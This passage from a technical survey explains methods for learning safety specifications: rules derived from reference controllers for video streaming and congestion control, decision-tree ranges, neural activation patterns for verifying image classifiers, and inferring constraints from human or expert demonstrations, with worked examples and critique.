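| Congestion control | BBR (reference) | 74% | 81% |
| Congestion control | Cubic (reference) | 79% | 79% |
| Congestion control | Aurora (three versions) | 96–100% | 100% |

For comparison, rules that Eliyahu and colleagues wrote by hand in 2021 applied to at most 7% of the references' test situations. The generated rules therefore describe far more of what the references do.

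But the planning reference breaks rules in 13% of the situations they cover, even though those rules were derived partly from its own behaviour. The rectangles probably cause this, since they include situations where the reference behaved differently or where there were too few observations to count. The networks satisfy the video rules more often than the planning reference does.

Chaudhary and colleagues then ran a verifier on the rules. It found violations of 20 of the 30 rules for the smallest version of Pensieve, 22 for the middle one and 28 for the largest. It proved only five, two and one, respectively, and ran out of time on the rest. These results are compatible with a confidence of 97% or more, because confidence depends on the situations that came up in the test runs, whereas the verifier checks every situation inside the rectangle.

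Some of the violations are obvious mistakes. In one, the buffer held a single chunk and the last download had been slow, yet the largest network chose the highest bitrate, which risks a stall. The buffer-based reference would have chosen 300 kbps. Other violations may reflect a bad rule, and the verifier can't distinguish the two cases.

### What the references pass on

The 30 video rules are too loose in one respect. They all allow 750 kbps, so a network that always chose that bitrate would satisfy the whole specification, whatever the connection speed. Only one rule forbids the lowest bitrate. The buffer can hold 60 seconds of video, but no rule applies when it holds more than 14.8 seconds, which may be why the rules cover so few of Pensieve's situations.

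The rules can also be too strict. One forbids 4300 kbps whenever the buffer holds between 4 and 14.8 seconds of video and each of the last three downloads took between 0.2 and 11.8 seconds. Suppose the buffer holds 14 seconds and the last three chunks, at 300 kbps, each arrived in 0.2 seconds. At that speed, a chunk at 4300 kbps would arrive in about 2.9 seconds, less than the four seconds it takes to play. The rule forbids this highest bitrate even though it would be safe and look much better.

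Both errors follow from how SpecTRA uses the logs. It allows a poor choice if either reference made it, and forbids a good choice if neither did. Adding references makes it forbid fewer good choices but allow more poor ones, because each new reference can lengthen the list of permitted outputs in a box but never shorten it. Chaudhary and colleagues used two references per task because they expected that with more, fewer boxes would have any guidance.

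The congestion-control result is weaker. SpecTRA reduced Aurora's output to three possibilities (raise the sending rate, lower it or leave it unchanged) and produced a single rule, which forbids leaving the rate unchanged over a wide range of conditions. Aurora's output is a real number that is hardly ever exactly zero, so the rule's perfect confidence is not very informative. The two references broke the rule in about a fifth of the situations it covered.

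The rule also misses a known fault. Eliyahu and colleagues had found that Aurora sometimes kept lowering its rate to the minimum even when network conditions were excellent. A neural network that did this at every step would satisfy the rule. Chaudhary and colleagues retrained a version of Aurora that then earned less than half the original's reward (1,380 against 3,274). This version broke the handwritten rules in 99% of the test situations to which they applied, but satisfied the generated rule in all of them.

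Given these problems, Chaudhary and colleagues sensibly offer their specifications as guidance, not strict requirements. A network meant to outperform the references must sometimes depart from them. The logs don't show which departures are improvements, so someone who understands video streaming still has to review each violation. The rules at least make this feasible, because they refer to seconds and bitrates.

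### Learning ranges from recorded answers

For some tasks, the records contain the right answer for each input, so no trusted program is needed. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of data. (A later program for language-model agents has the same name but is unrelated.) One of its tasks is to predict a mobile network's throughput, the amount of data that gets through per second, from the last four values. The log later records the actual throughput.

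A rule for this task might be that if the last four values were all between 40 and 50, the prediction must also be between 40 and 50. An interval is convex, so a designer could build such a rule into the safe predictor used for aircraft. The designer would still have to choose the ranges, and Jin and colleagues describe two useless ways to do it.

At one extreme, a single rule allows any prediction, whatever the last four values were. This rule is never wrong, but every network satisfies it. At the other extreme, each recorded case gets its own rule. If the log contains 41, 43, 44, 46 and then 47, the rule requires the network to predict exactly 47 from 41, 43, 44, 46. These rules fit the log perfectly but do not cover 41, 43, 44, 45. Between the extremes, a rule with wider input ranges covers more situations, but their outcomes vary more, so its output range must also widen or the rule will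 be wrong more often.

Jin and colleagues measure this trade-off on data they did not use to generate the rules. A data point is a true positive (TP) if at least one rule covers its input and its output satisfies all the rules that do. It is a false positive (FP) if its output breaks one of them, and a false negative (FN) if no rule covers it. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

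Precision measures accuracy and recall measures coverage. The rule that covers everything would score 100% on both, so Jin and colleagues first remove any rule whose output range is wider than a set fraction of the full range (10% in their experiments). If the output is a category, the rule must allow exactly one category. Rules that each fit a single recorded case have low recall because new data rarely repeat old data exactly.

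The AutoSpec paper compares three ways of choosing the input ranges. A grid cuts each input's range into ten equal parts. Clustering groups similar inputs and draws a box around each group. AutoSpec itself uses a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one input, choosing each threshold to make the outputs within each part as similar as possible. The thresholds leading to each final part, or leaf, define a box.

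The training data in the box then determine the output range. If the output is a category, the rule requires the most common one. If it is a number, the rule requires it to lie within one standard deviation of the average. For outputs that follow a bell curve, this excludes about a third of the data used to produce the rule. In the throughput task, Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing throughput into ten bands and predicting the band.

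A human expert also wrote rules for this task, assuming that steady throughput stays steady and that rising or falling throughput continues its trend. These rules had a precision of 91% but a recall of 45%, because much of the data followed neither pattern. In the original version of the paper, the $F_1$ scores were 99.2% for the tree, 87.9% for the grid and 59.9% for the expert's rules. In the revised version, however, the tree scores 83.6% on throughput and the grid 87.2%, so the tree may have no advantage on this task.

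The grid is impractical when there are many inputs. It has 10,000 cells for four inputs, but would need $10^{78}$ for a task with 78 inputs that classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. Jin and colleagues stopped the grid program after six hours without a result. In the original version, the tree had a precision of 98.4% on this task. On a radio task with 4,096 inputs, its precision was only 43%, so its rules were wrong for more than half of the test data.

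### Gaps in the data

The tree's recall was 100% on all four tasks in the original version because every possible input ends up in some leaf. As long as no leaf loses its rule, the rules cover everything, including situations that nobody recorded. Suppose the recorded throughput never exceeded 100 and the tree's last split was at 90. The rule for values above 90 has no upper limit, so it applies at 10,000 as well as at 95. The precision score can't reveal the error, because the test data come from the same recordings and contain nothing above 100 either.

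The revised paper adds a formal bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the error rate in a sample is likely to be from the true rate. In its standard form, if a specification is wrong on a share $\hat e$ of $n$ independent test points, then with probability at least 95% its true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \le \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} .$$

The throughput test in the original paper had 171,375 points, which would give a margin of only 0.3 percentage points. But Jin and colleagues count errors over the whole dataset. A box with 50 test points could be wrong about all of them and add just 0.03 percentage points to the overall error rate. For that box alone, the margin would be 17 percentage points. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the rare situations are the dangerous ones.

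The inequality also requires points drawn independently from the conditions in which the network will work. Successive, overlapping stretches of a throughput log share most of their values, so they are not independent. Jin and colleagues warn that the guarantees may fail if conditions change after the data were collected.

Another difficulty is that a specification learned in this way is itself a predictor, and it can be wrong. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on the same throughput dataset and used a verifier to look for inputs on which the network broke the tree's rules. In one case, throughput had been rising steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall, which most people would agree was wrong. In general, though, when a network and a tree trained on the same data disagree, this shows only that one of them is wrong, and networks are popular for such tasks partly because they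 often predict better than simpler models.

### Patterns inside the network

Ranges work badly for images because two pictures of the same thing can differ in nearly every pixel. Most work on verifying image classifiers therefore uses small neighbourhoods around images with known labels. The aim is to prove that the network still gives the known label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount $\epsilon$.

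Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) show how little this covers in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image differs by 0.53 in the pixel where they differ most. But changing each pixel of that training image by at most 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8. An error-free neighbourhood around the training image must therefore be smaller than 0.2, which is too small to include the test image. Like the rules that each fit a single case of throughput, these neighbourhoods hardly ever cover new data.

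Their alternative describes the input set by what happens inside the network. In the networks they study, each neuron is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output is positive). Images of the same digit tend to switch the same neurons on and off even if their pixels differ. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. The specification is that any input that produces the pattern for a 1 must be classified as a 1.

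To find the pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run all the training images with that label through the network and count how often each neuron is on. They choose a threshold $\delta$ above one half. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least a share $\delta$ of the images, and off if it is on for at most a share $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.99$, a neuron that is on for 995 of 1,000 images must be on, while one that is on for 600 can be either on or off.

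Lowering $\delta$ fixes more neurons, so fewer images fit the pattern. This is the same trade-off between coverage and accuracy as with ranges. Adding up the results for all ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Threshold $\delta$ | Images that fit their own digit's pattern | Cases where an image fits another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
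| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.99, at least 99% of the training images agree with the pattern at each fixed neuron. But an image has to agree at every fixed neuron to fit the whole pattern, and different images disagree at different neurons, so the share that fits is much lower.

Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible input that fits the 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) fit this pattern. The average over all ten digits is 78%, though the paper's abstract presents the 84% as a figure for MNIST as a whole. The patterns are still a large improvement on the neighbourhoods, which covered none of the test images.

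They also proved that no input can fit the 0.99 patterns of two different digits. At a threshold of 1.00, they could construct inputs that fit any two patterns at once, because the patterns are so loose.

They then combined patterns with neighbourhoods. They took seven MNIST images for which a small change was known to fool the network and restricted the verifier to changed images that fit the 0.99 pattern. It could then prove six of the seven safe for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, six times the largest change in the competition from which the images came. On CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, it could prove three of seven images safe for changes of up to 0.12, but only with the stricter 0.90 patterns, and the proofs ruled out only a single wrong label. This doesn't make the network more robust. The altered images still fool it, but the specification no longer covers them because they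 don't fit the pattern.

### A specification from the network it is meant to judge

The obvious objection to activation patterns is that they come from the network under test. The proof for the digit 1 shows that the network outputs a 1 when certain neurons are on and others are off, which relates one part of the network to another. The proof does not address whether the image shows a 1, and the verified region may also include meaningless noise that happens to produce the same pattern.

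If the network misreads a sloppy 7 because the digit activates the same neurons as a 1, then the 7 fits the pattern for a 1 and the proof certifies the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues show such a test image, labelled 7, that fits their verified pattern for a 1. They attribute the mismatch to a questionable label, and some of these digits are hard even for people to read. But the method would have given the same result if the label had been right and the network wrong.

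The specification depends on the labels as well as the network, because the labels determine which images contribute to each pattern. If someone swapped the labels of all the 1s and 7s before training, the network would learn the swapped labels, Geng and colleagues' procedure would find equally clear patterns, and the verifier could prove that images of a 7 are classified as a 1.

Testing the patterns on images that the network hasn't seen provides some independent evidence. If nearly all the images that fit the pattern for a 1 are 1s, fitting the pattern is a good sign that the answer is right. The proof also guarantees that the network gives the same output for every input that fits the pattern. A running system could accept answers for images that fit and send the rest, including about a sixth of all genuine 1s, to a person.

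Patterns are also less useful because they depend on a particular network. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that their own rules apply to any network for the same task, and that people can check them against what they know about the task. People can't check a list of neurons this way, and the same neuron may respond to something else after retraining, so the retrained network needs a new pattern. Developers therefore can't use patterns to decide which of two networks is better or to set requirements before training.

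### Patterns with fewer neurons

A pattern from this procedure fixes every neuron on which enough images agree, even if many of those neurons don't matter for the answer. A pattern that fixes fewer neurons fits more inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for patterns from which no neuron can be removed without the proof failing.

The basic algorithm begins with the full pattern and checks that the verifier can prove it. It then frees one neuron and runs the verifier again. If the proof still works, the neuron stays free; otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. The algorithm needs to try each neuron only once, because freeing a neuron always enlarges the set of inputs. If freeing a neuron breaks the proof now, it would also break the proof later, when more neurons are free.

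This takes up to one run of the verifier per neuron, and each run can be slow. A faster version frees many randomly chosen neurons at once. If the final pattern has $s$ neurons out of $|N|$, the number of runs grows in proportion to $s \log |N|$. This version therefore saves the most runs when $s$ is small.

Another shortcut uses inputs known to fool the network. Suppose a verified pattern requires neuron 1 to be on, neuron 2 off and neuron 4 on, with neuron 3 free. A misclassified input turns neurons 1 and 3 on and neurons 2 and 4 off. It differs from the pattern only at neuron 4, so neuron 4 must stay fixed, because freeing it would make the pattern include the misclassified input. If a misclassified input differs from the pattern at several neurons, at least one of those neurons must stay fixed, and the algorithm keeps them all as candidates. Geng and colleagues applied this to VGG-19,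 an image network too large for current verifiers, so the patterns they found are unproven estimates.

They illustrate the gain with ACAS Xu, the version of the aircraft collision avoidance system for drones. For one kind of head-on encounter, they measured what share of the situations belonging to the advisory "weak left" each specification could cover:

| Specification | Share covered |
|---|---|
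| Neighbourhoods around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing neurons | 32.43% |

Even the best pattern leaves about two thirds of the region without a guarantee. In the rest, it guarantees only that the network will advise a weak left turn, not that the turn will keep the two aircraft apart.

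## People walking around an obstacle: inferring the most likely constraint

We can learn about what people avoid from how they move, provided we know where they would otherwise have gone. If sixteen people cross a room and all of them walk around the middle, there is probably something on the floor there.

A robot that shares a room with people may need to infer where an obstacle is from how they walk around it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a robot that uses a person's known goal to predict their path. If the person steps around an obstacle that isn't in the robot's model, the prediction is wrong and the robot can get dangerously close. In that paper, the robot lowers its confidence in its predictions when the person departs from them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and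 Sastry, 2019) shows how to work out where the obstacle is. Many later papers build on this method, including *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which replaces the list of forbidden cells with a neural network.

In *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee (2020) explains that he wanted to learn from safe behaviour because his earlier work with colleagues had yielded information only when things were already going badly. In that work, they learned people's safety limits from the moments when those people judged a robot to be unsafe.

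### The nominal model

The method needs a nominal model, which is a Markov decision process, complete with its reward, that describes the situation without the unknown constraint.

A nominal model can be generic, allowing far more than any particular case would. A generic model of driving might include speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s², while recordings of one car on one road might show that it never exceeds 100 km/h or 4 m/s². Alternatively, the model can be a baseline that describes a particular system at a time when people understood it well, such as a room before someone put a box in it. The inferred constraints represent what has changed since then.

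In the driving example, 100 km/h is the speed limit, but 4 m/s² is the engine's maximum acceleration. The method treats both as constraints because both explain why certain behaviour never appears in the data. Anyone who wants a safety specification has to separate them afterwards, or a car with a better engine will be restricted to the old car's maximum acceleration.

### How likely each path is

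We also need to know how often people would take each path if nothing were in the way. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues had used in 2008 to infer rewards from behaviour. It gives every permitted path $\xi$ the probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

and every other path a probability of zero. Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the path, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ describes how closely people stick to the best path. If it is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best one. Scobee and Sastry absorb $\beta$ into the reward, which amounts to setting it to 1. Each extra unit of reward then makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

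Suppose four paths lead across a park to a gate. Paths A, B, C and D have rewards of −2, −3, −4 and −8, so A is the most convenient and D the least. Everyone takes C. Under the nominal model, the probability of C is

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-2}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}+e^{-8}} \approx 0.090,$$

which is hard to reconcile with everyone taking it. Banning some of the other paths makes C more likely:

| Banned paths | A | B | C | D |
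|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| A | – | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.879 | – | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| A and B | – | – | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| A, B and D | – | – | 1.000 | – |

Banning A helps much more than banning B because A is the path most people would have taken. Banning both makes C almost certain, and banning D as well adds almost nothing.

The same reasoning works for any set of walks. If $N$ people choose independently and $K$ is a constraint that permits all their walks, the probability of the data is

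$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N \mid K) = \frac{1}{Z(K)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)} .$$

If $K$ forbids any of the walks, the probability is zero. The product doesn't depend on $K$, so among the constraints that allow every walk, the one with the smallest $Z(K)$ makes the walks most likely. This is the constraint that forbids the paths with the most total probability under the nominal model. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints are equally plausible beforehand, so it is also the most likely constraint given the walks.

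Chou and colleagues inferred constraints from shorter routes that nobody took, but they could not tell which of the possible explanations was most probable. Scobee and Sastry rank the explanations to identify the most probable one.

### Adding one constraint at a time

In a real room, the constraint could be any combination of forbidden places, actions and features, such as a patch of wet floor. There are usually too many combinations to check, so Scobee and Sastry use a greedy algorithm, which adds one cell, action or feature at a time.

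For each candidate, the algorithm calculates the share of currently expected paths that include it at least once. It then picks the candidate with the largest share, ignoring any that appear in the recorded walks. If banning this candidate improves the predictions enough, the algorithm keeps the ban, recalculates the expected paths and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops.

The improvement is a drop in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the data:

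$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{\xi} P_{\text{data}}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{data}}(\xi)}{P_{\text{model}}(\xi)} .$$

When everyone takes C, the divergence equals $-\ln P(C)$. It starts at 2.41, falls to 1.32 after the ban on A, and to 0.02 after the ban on B. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 for their main results. With that threshold, the algorithm bans A and B and then stops, because banning D would reduce the divergence by only 0.02.

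The formulas imply that banning a share $m$ of the expected paths reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-m)$. With a threshold of 0.1, each new ban must therefore remove more than 9.5% of the paths still expected under the model.

Picking the best candidate at each step doesn't always give the best combination, but the shortfall is limited. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ steps, the algorithm has removed at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ times as much probability as the best possible set of $i$ constraints. This is 75% for two constraints, 70% for three and never less than 63%. The guarantee covers only how much probability the algorithm removes and doesn't show that the constraints are correct.

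### Why the stopping rule matters

Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would go on to ban D, and in a real room it would ban every cell that nobody happened to step on. The formula ranks banning all those cells as the best constraint because it leaves the fewest alternatives to the recorded walks. Scobee and Sastry also mention that a designer can avoid this result by restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints or by subtracting a penalty for each additional ban.

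But none of these remedies shows whether D is safe. Suppose D crosses an old footbridge that may be rotten. If A and B are closed, 98.2% of people would take C if the bridge were sound, and 100% would take it if they knew the bridge was rotten. When few people would take a route even if it were safe, their choices give almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three different forbidden areas that explain the same detour. The barrier across the middle matters because it explains why the expert took the detour. Forbidden rows at the top and bottom of the grid have little effect on the expert's route, so the data barely show whether they exist.

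The threshold also doesn't depend on the number of walks. Scobee and Sastry chose the divergence for this reason, since a dataset's probability depends on its size even when each walk is equally likely. The drawback is that one person taking C leads to the same two bans as a thousand people taking it, although about one person in eleven would take C if every path were open.

The opposite problem arises with a lot of data. If A and B are closed and a thousand people cross the park, the model predicts that 18 of them will take D. If none do, this is strong evidence that D is closed, but the algorithm still doesn't ban it. I don't consider this a mistake, because the evidence depends on how many people would take a very inconvenient path, which the model may predict badly. If $\beta$ were 2 instead of 1, it would predict that fewer than one person in a thousand would take D.

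### Tests on a grid and in a room

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and could move in eight directions. Its reward was minus the distance it travelled. Some cells produced a "green" or "blue" feature. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified constraints on features, actions and states, in that order. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

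They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten sets of simulated data for each setting. Lower thresholds led to more false constraints, and more demonstrations led to fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the data closely even when many of the inferred constraints were false, so a good fit is weak evidence that a constraint is real.

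The other experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and allowed the algorithm to ban cells but not actions. They used standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a distance-based reward from recordings of people doing the same task without the obstacle. This reward reflected how strongly people prefer short paths, so the walks with the obstacle showed where something else was affecting their choices.

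The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three that were free. With the marked cells banned, the model already gave a low probability to paths through the rest of the obstacle, so banning the rest would have improved the predictions too little to pass the threshold. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold could fill in the missing cells but might also add more false ones.

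This result is good enough to predict where these people will walk, but it could be dangerous for a robot that crosses the room in another direction, because the robot's shortest path might run through obstacle cells that the algorithm left unmarked. With smaller cells and the same threshold, the algorithm might mark even less of the obstacle, because each cell would lie on fewer paths. The experiment used one obstacle and one pair of start and goal positions, so it shows that the method can work on real human movement but not how reliably.

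### When the assumptions fail

The inference depends heavily on the reward the learner assumes. Suppose C passes a popular coffee kiosk, so its reward is really +2. About 98% of people will take C even if all four paths are open. A learner who thinks the reward is −4 will wrongly infer that A and B are forbidden. Recording the same people before the suspected change would help by showing that they already preferred C. The learner's reward must be able to represent that preference, though, and a reward based only on distance can't. Later methods try to infer constraints when the demonstrators' goals are unknown.

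People may also depart from the maximum-entropy model, which allows for mistakes but assumes that a worse path is always less likely. Someone who walks the same way every morning out of habit may not have compared the alternatives. The formula also treats each walk as an independent choice, so a guide leading thirty tourists along C counts as thirty-one choices.

Violations are a more serious problem because a single one can prevent the algorithm from learning a constraint. If 99 people take C and one takes A, the algorithm can't ban A, even though nearly everyone avoided it. It still bans B, and the resulting model predicts that 88 people in 100 will take A. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

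*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) does this by learning a penalty for each violation instead of a ban. In the park, a penalty of about 6.6 on A would make C 99 times as likely as A, which matches the data. This suits rules that people sometimes break for good reasons, such as a speed limit in an emergency, but a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. Glazier and colleagues tested their method on grids like Scobee and Sastry's, with a penalty of 50 for each violation and a 10% chance that each action would be replaced by a random move. They report that it performs about as well as earlier methods, while also handling soft constraints and random movement.

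### When movement is partly random

The formula for the probability of a path assumes that people's actions determine exactly where they go. On ice, someone who aims to walk past a hole may slide into it. If we still made the probability of each path proportional to $e^{R}$, we would be assuming that people can choose whether they slip.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, use maximum causal entropy instead, which makes each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Their calculation works backwards from the end of the walk:

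$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)} .$$

The value $Q$ of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value $V$ of the states $s'$ it might lead to. The sum in $V$ covers only permitted actions, so adding a constraint lowers $V$. The best new constraint lowers $V$ at the start the most without ruling out any demonstration. If transitions aren't random, $e^{V}$ at the start equals $Z$, so the ranking of constraints is the same as before.

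A complete ban on entering a cell is often too strict when people can slip, because it also rules out every step with even a tiny risk of ending up there. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which permit an action if its probability of leading to a forbidden cell $x$ is at most $\psi(x)$. The algorithm sets $\psi(x)$ to the lowest value that permits every demonstrated action and leaves at least one permitted action in each neighbouring cell. The estimate therefore depends on the riskiest step in the data, so a single reckless demonstrator can raise it.

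The test used a simulated grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction, with $\psi$ set to 0.25 for both the true and the candidate constraints. With seven other directions, the chance of slipping into any particular neighbouring cell is about 1.4%, while a deliberate step into it succeeds 90% of the time. Agents could therefore walk past a forbidden cell but not deliberately step into it. Because $\psi$ was fixed in advance, the test didn't show whether the algorithm can learn how much risk people accept.

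McPherson and colleagues gave the algorithm 100 demonstrations and report that it had recovered the true constraints after five picks. Its sixth pick was a false constraint on the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited, because it couldn't identify the true constraints that remained outside that area.

Recording only the successes is also risky when outcomes are random. Suppose half of all walkers cross a stream on a plank and half use a bridge, and 20% of those on the plank fall in. If we record only the people who arrive dry, 44% of the people in our data used the plank and none fell. Scobee and Sastry correct for this kind of selection in an appendix, but their correction requires knowing how often each action leads to a forbidden state.

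### Probabilities instead of a single answer

The greedy algorithm returns one constraint and doesn't indicate how certain each part of it is. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints instead.

The park is simple enough to work this out by hand. Each of A, B and D could be open or closed, which gives eight possible constraints. If all eight are equally likely at first, each path has a 50% chance of being closed. We then multiply the initial probability of each constraint by the probability of the observed walks under it, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If everyone we observe takes C, the probabilities change as follows:

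| People observed | A closed | B closed | D closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 51% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The greedy algorithm bans both A and B after observing one person, although the table still gives a 24% chance that B is open at that point. It also leaves D open, as if it were safe, although the table shows that observing three people tells us almost nothing about D. The 51% probability that D is closed comes almost entirely from the initial assumption. If we had started with a 5% chance that each path was closed, the probability for D would still be about 5%. It rises to 86% after a hundred people because the model predicts that nearly two of them would have taken D if it were open.

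With hundreds of cells, there are too many possible constraints to list, so the program draws a sample. Liu and colleagues describe how it proposes a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, works out how someone would behave under those constraints, and calculates how likely the recorded behaviour would be. Constraints that explain the data well appear more often in the sample. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that this method gave more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier ones. It also works with fragments of walks. But the method is slow because the program must compute a new policy for each proposal, and it is practical mainly when the number of states is finite.

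*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids calculating new policies by asking a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The program only has to calculate the reward of each recorded run under a proposed penalty and check that runs in better groups score higher. The person can also say how far apart the groups are, for example that the gap between good and bad is twice the gap between bad and very bad, which a ranking alone leaves out. In one of the paper's tests, the penalty was 10 for entering one region and 100 for entering another. The method still takes the rest of the reward as known, and it needs examples of violations, which the people walking around the obstacle did not provide.

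A distribution over constraints can also guide a robot's behaviour. For instance, the robot could avoid D until the probability that D is closed falls below 1%. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Subramanian and colleagues in which the user chooses a confidence level and the method returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The method can also indicate when it needs more demonstrations. For a path like D, however, confidence has to come mostly from the model's assumptions, because seeing more people take C would add very little information.

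It would be better to collect different demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) samples several constraints that fit the existing data and uses them to choose start and goal positions for the next demonstration. In the park, this could mean asking someone to walk between two points whose quickest route crosses the footbridge. If they go the long way round, the bridge is probably unsafe. If they walk across, the learner will infer that the bridge is permitted, which is correct only if the person knew its condition.

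## Highway driving: learning constraint functions with neural networks

The greedy algorithm from the park example compares possible bans one at a time, so it needs a list short enough for a computer to search. Highway driving has too many possibilities for this. In the main test below, the car observes 76 numbers at every step, including its speed and its distances from nearby vehicles. Dividing each number's values into just ten ranges would give $10^{76}$ combinations, and no collection of recordings could cover more than a tiny share of them.

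*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a feasibility $\phi(s,a)$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The feasibility of a whole run $\tau$ is the product of the feasibilities of its steps. Similar inputs usually give similar outputs, so the network can also score situations that never came up in the data. If it gives a low score to driving 15 metres behind a lorry, it will probably give 14 metres a low score too. The method estimates everything from sampled runs, so it doesn't need a formula for how actions change the state, but it still needs the reward to be given.

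### The training loop

Each round has two steps. The first trains a policy under the current constraint to maximize reward while keeping the average of $1-\phi(\tau)$ below a small limit. Training penalizes infeasibility, increasing the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and decreasing it otherwise. It also rewards randomness so that the policy follows the maximum-entropy model.

The second step compares the policy's runs with the demonstrations and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrations more likely. The direction of the adjustment is the gradient of the average log-likelihood $L$:

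$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(\tau_i)\; -\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ are the demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy from the first step. The first term raises the feasibility of the demonstrations, and the second lowers the feasibility of the policy's behaviour. The two terms cancel where the experts and the policy behave alike.

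In the park example, where everyone takes path C, we can work out the adjustments by hand. If every path starts with a feasibility of 1, the gradient with respect to the logarithm of a path's feasibility is the share of demonstrators who take that path minus the share of the policy's runs that take it.

| Path | Demonstrators | Policy, first round | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.664 | −0.664 |
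| B | 0 | 0.244 | −0.244 |
| C | 1 | 0.090 | +0.910 |
| D | 0 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

The network lowers A's feasibility most because the policy takes A most often. Suppose the first round reduces A's feasibility to 0.1 and leaves B and C at 1. The next policy takes A in 17% of its runs, B in 61% and C in 22%, so the second round lowers B's feasibility most. The rounds continue until the policy's runs resemble the demonstrations.

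Unlike the greedy algorithm, the network can also handle a few violations. If 99 people take C and one takes A, the network can reduce A's feasibility to about 0.001. The policy then takes A once in a hundred runs, as the people do.

Training a new policy in every round would be slow, so the program reuses old runs for several updates of the network. It weights each step in those runs by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old feasibility, and trains a new policy when the runs no longer represent what the policy would do.

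The gradient contains no information about places that neither the experts nor the policy visit, so the network's output there depends entirely on how it generalises from elsewhere. One way to test this generalisation is to give the learned constraint to a different agent. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* did this with a constraint learned from simulated four-legged robots, which had to stay out of a region behind them although walking backwards was easier. It transferred the constraint to the same robot with two legs disabled and, after retraining the network on position alone, to a simple point-shaped robot.

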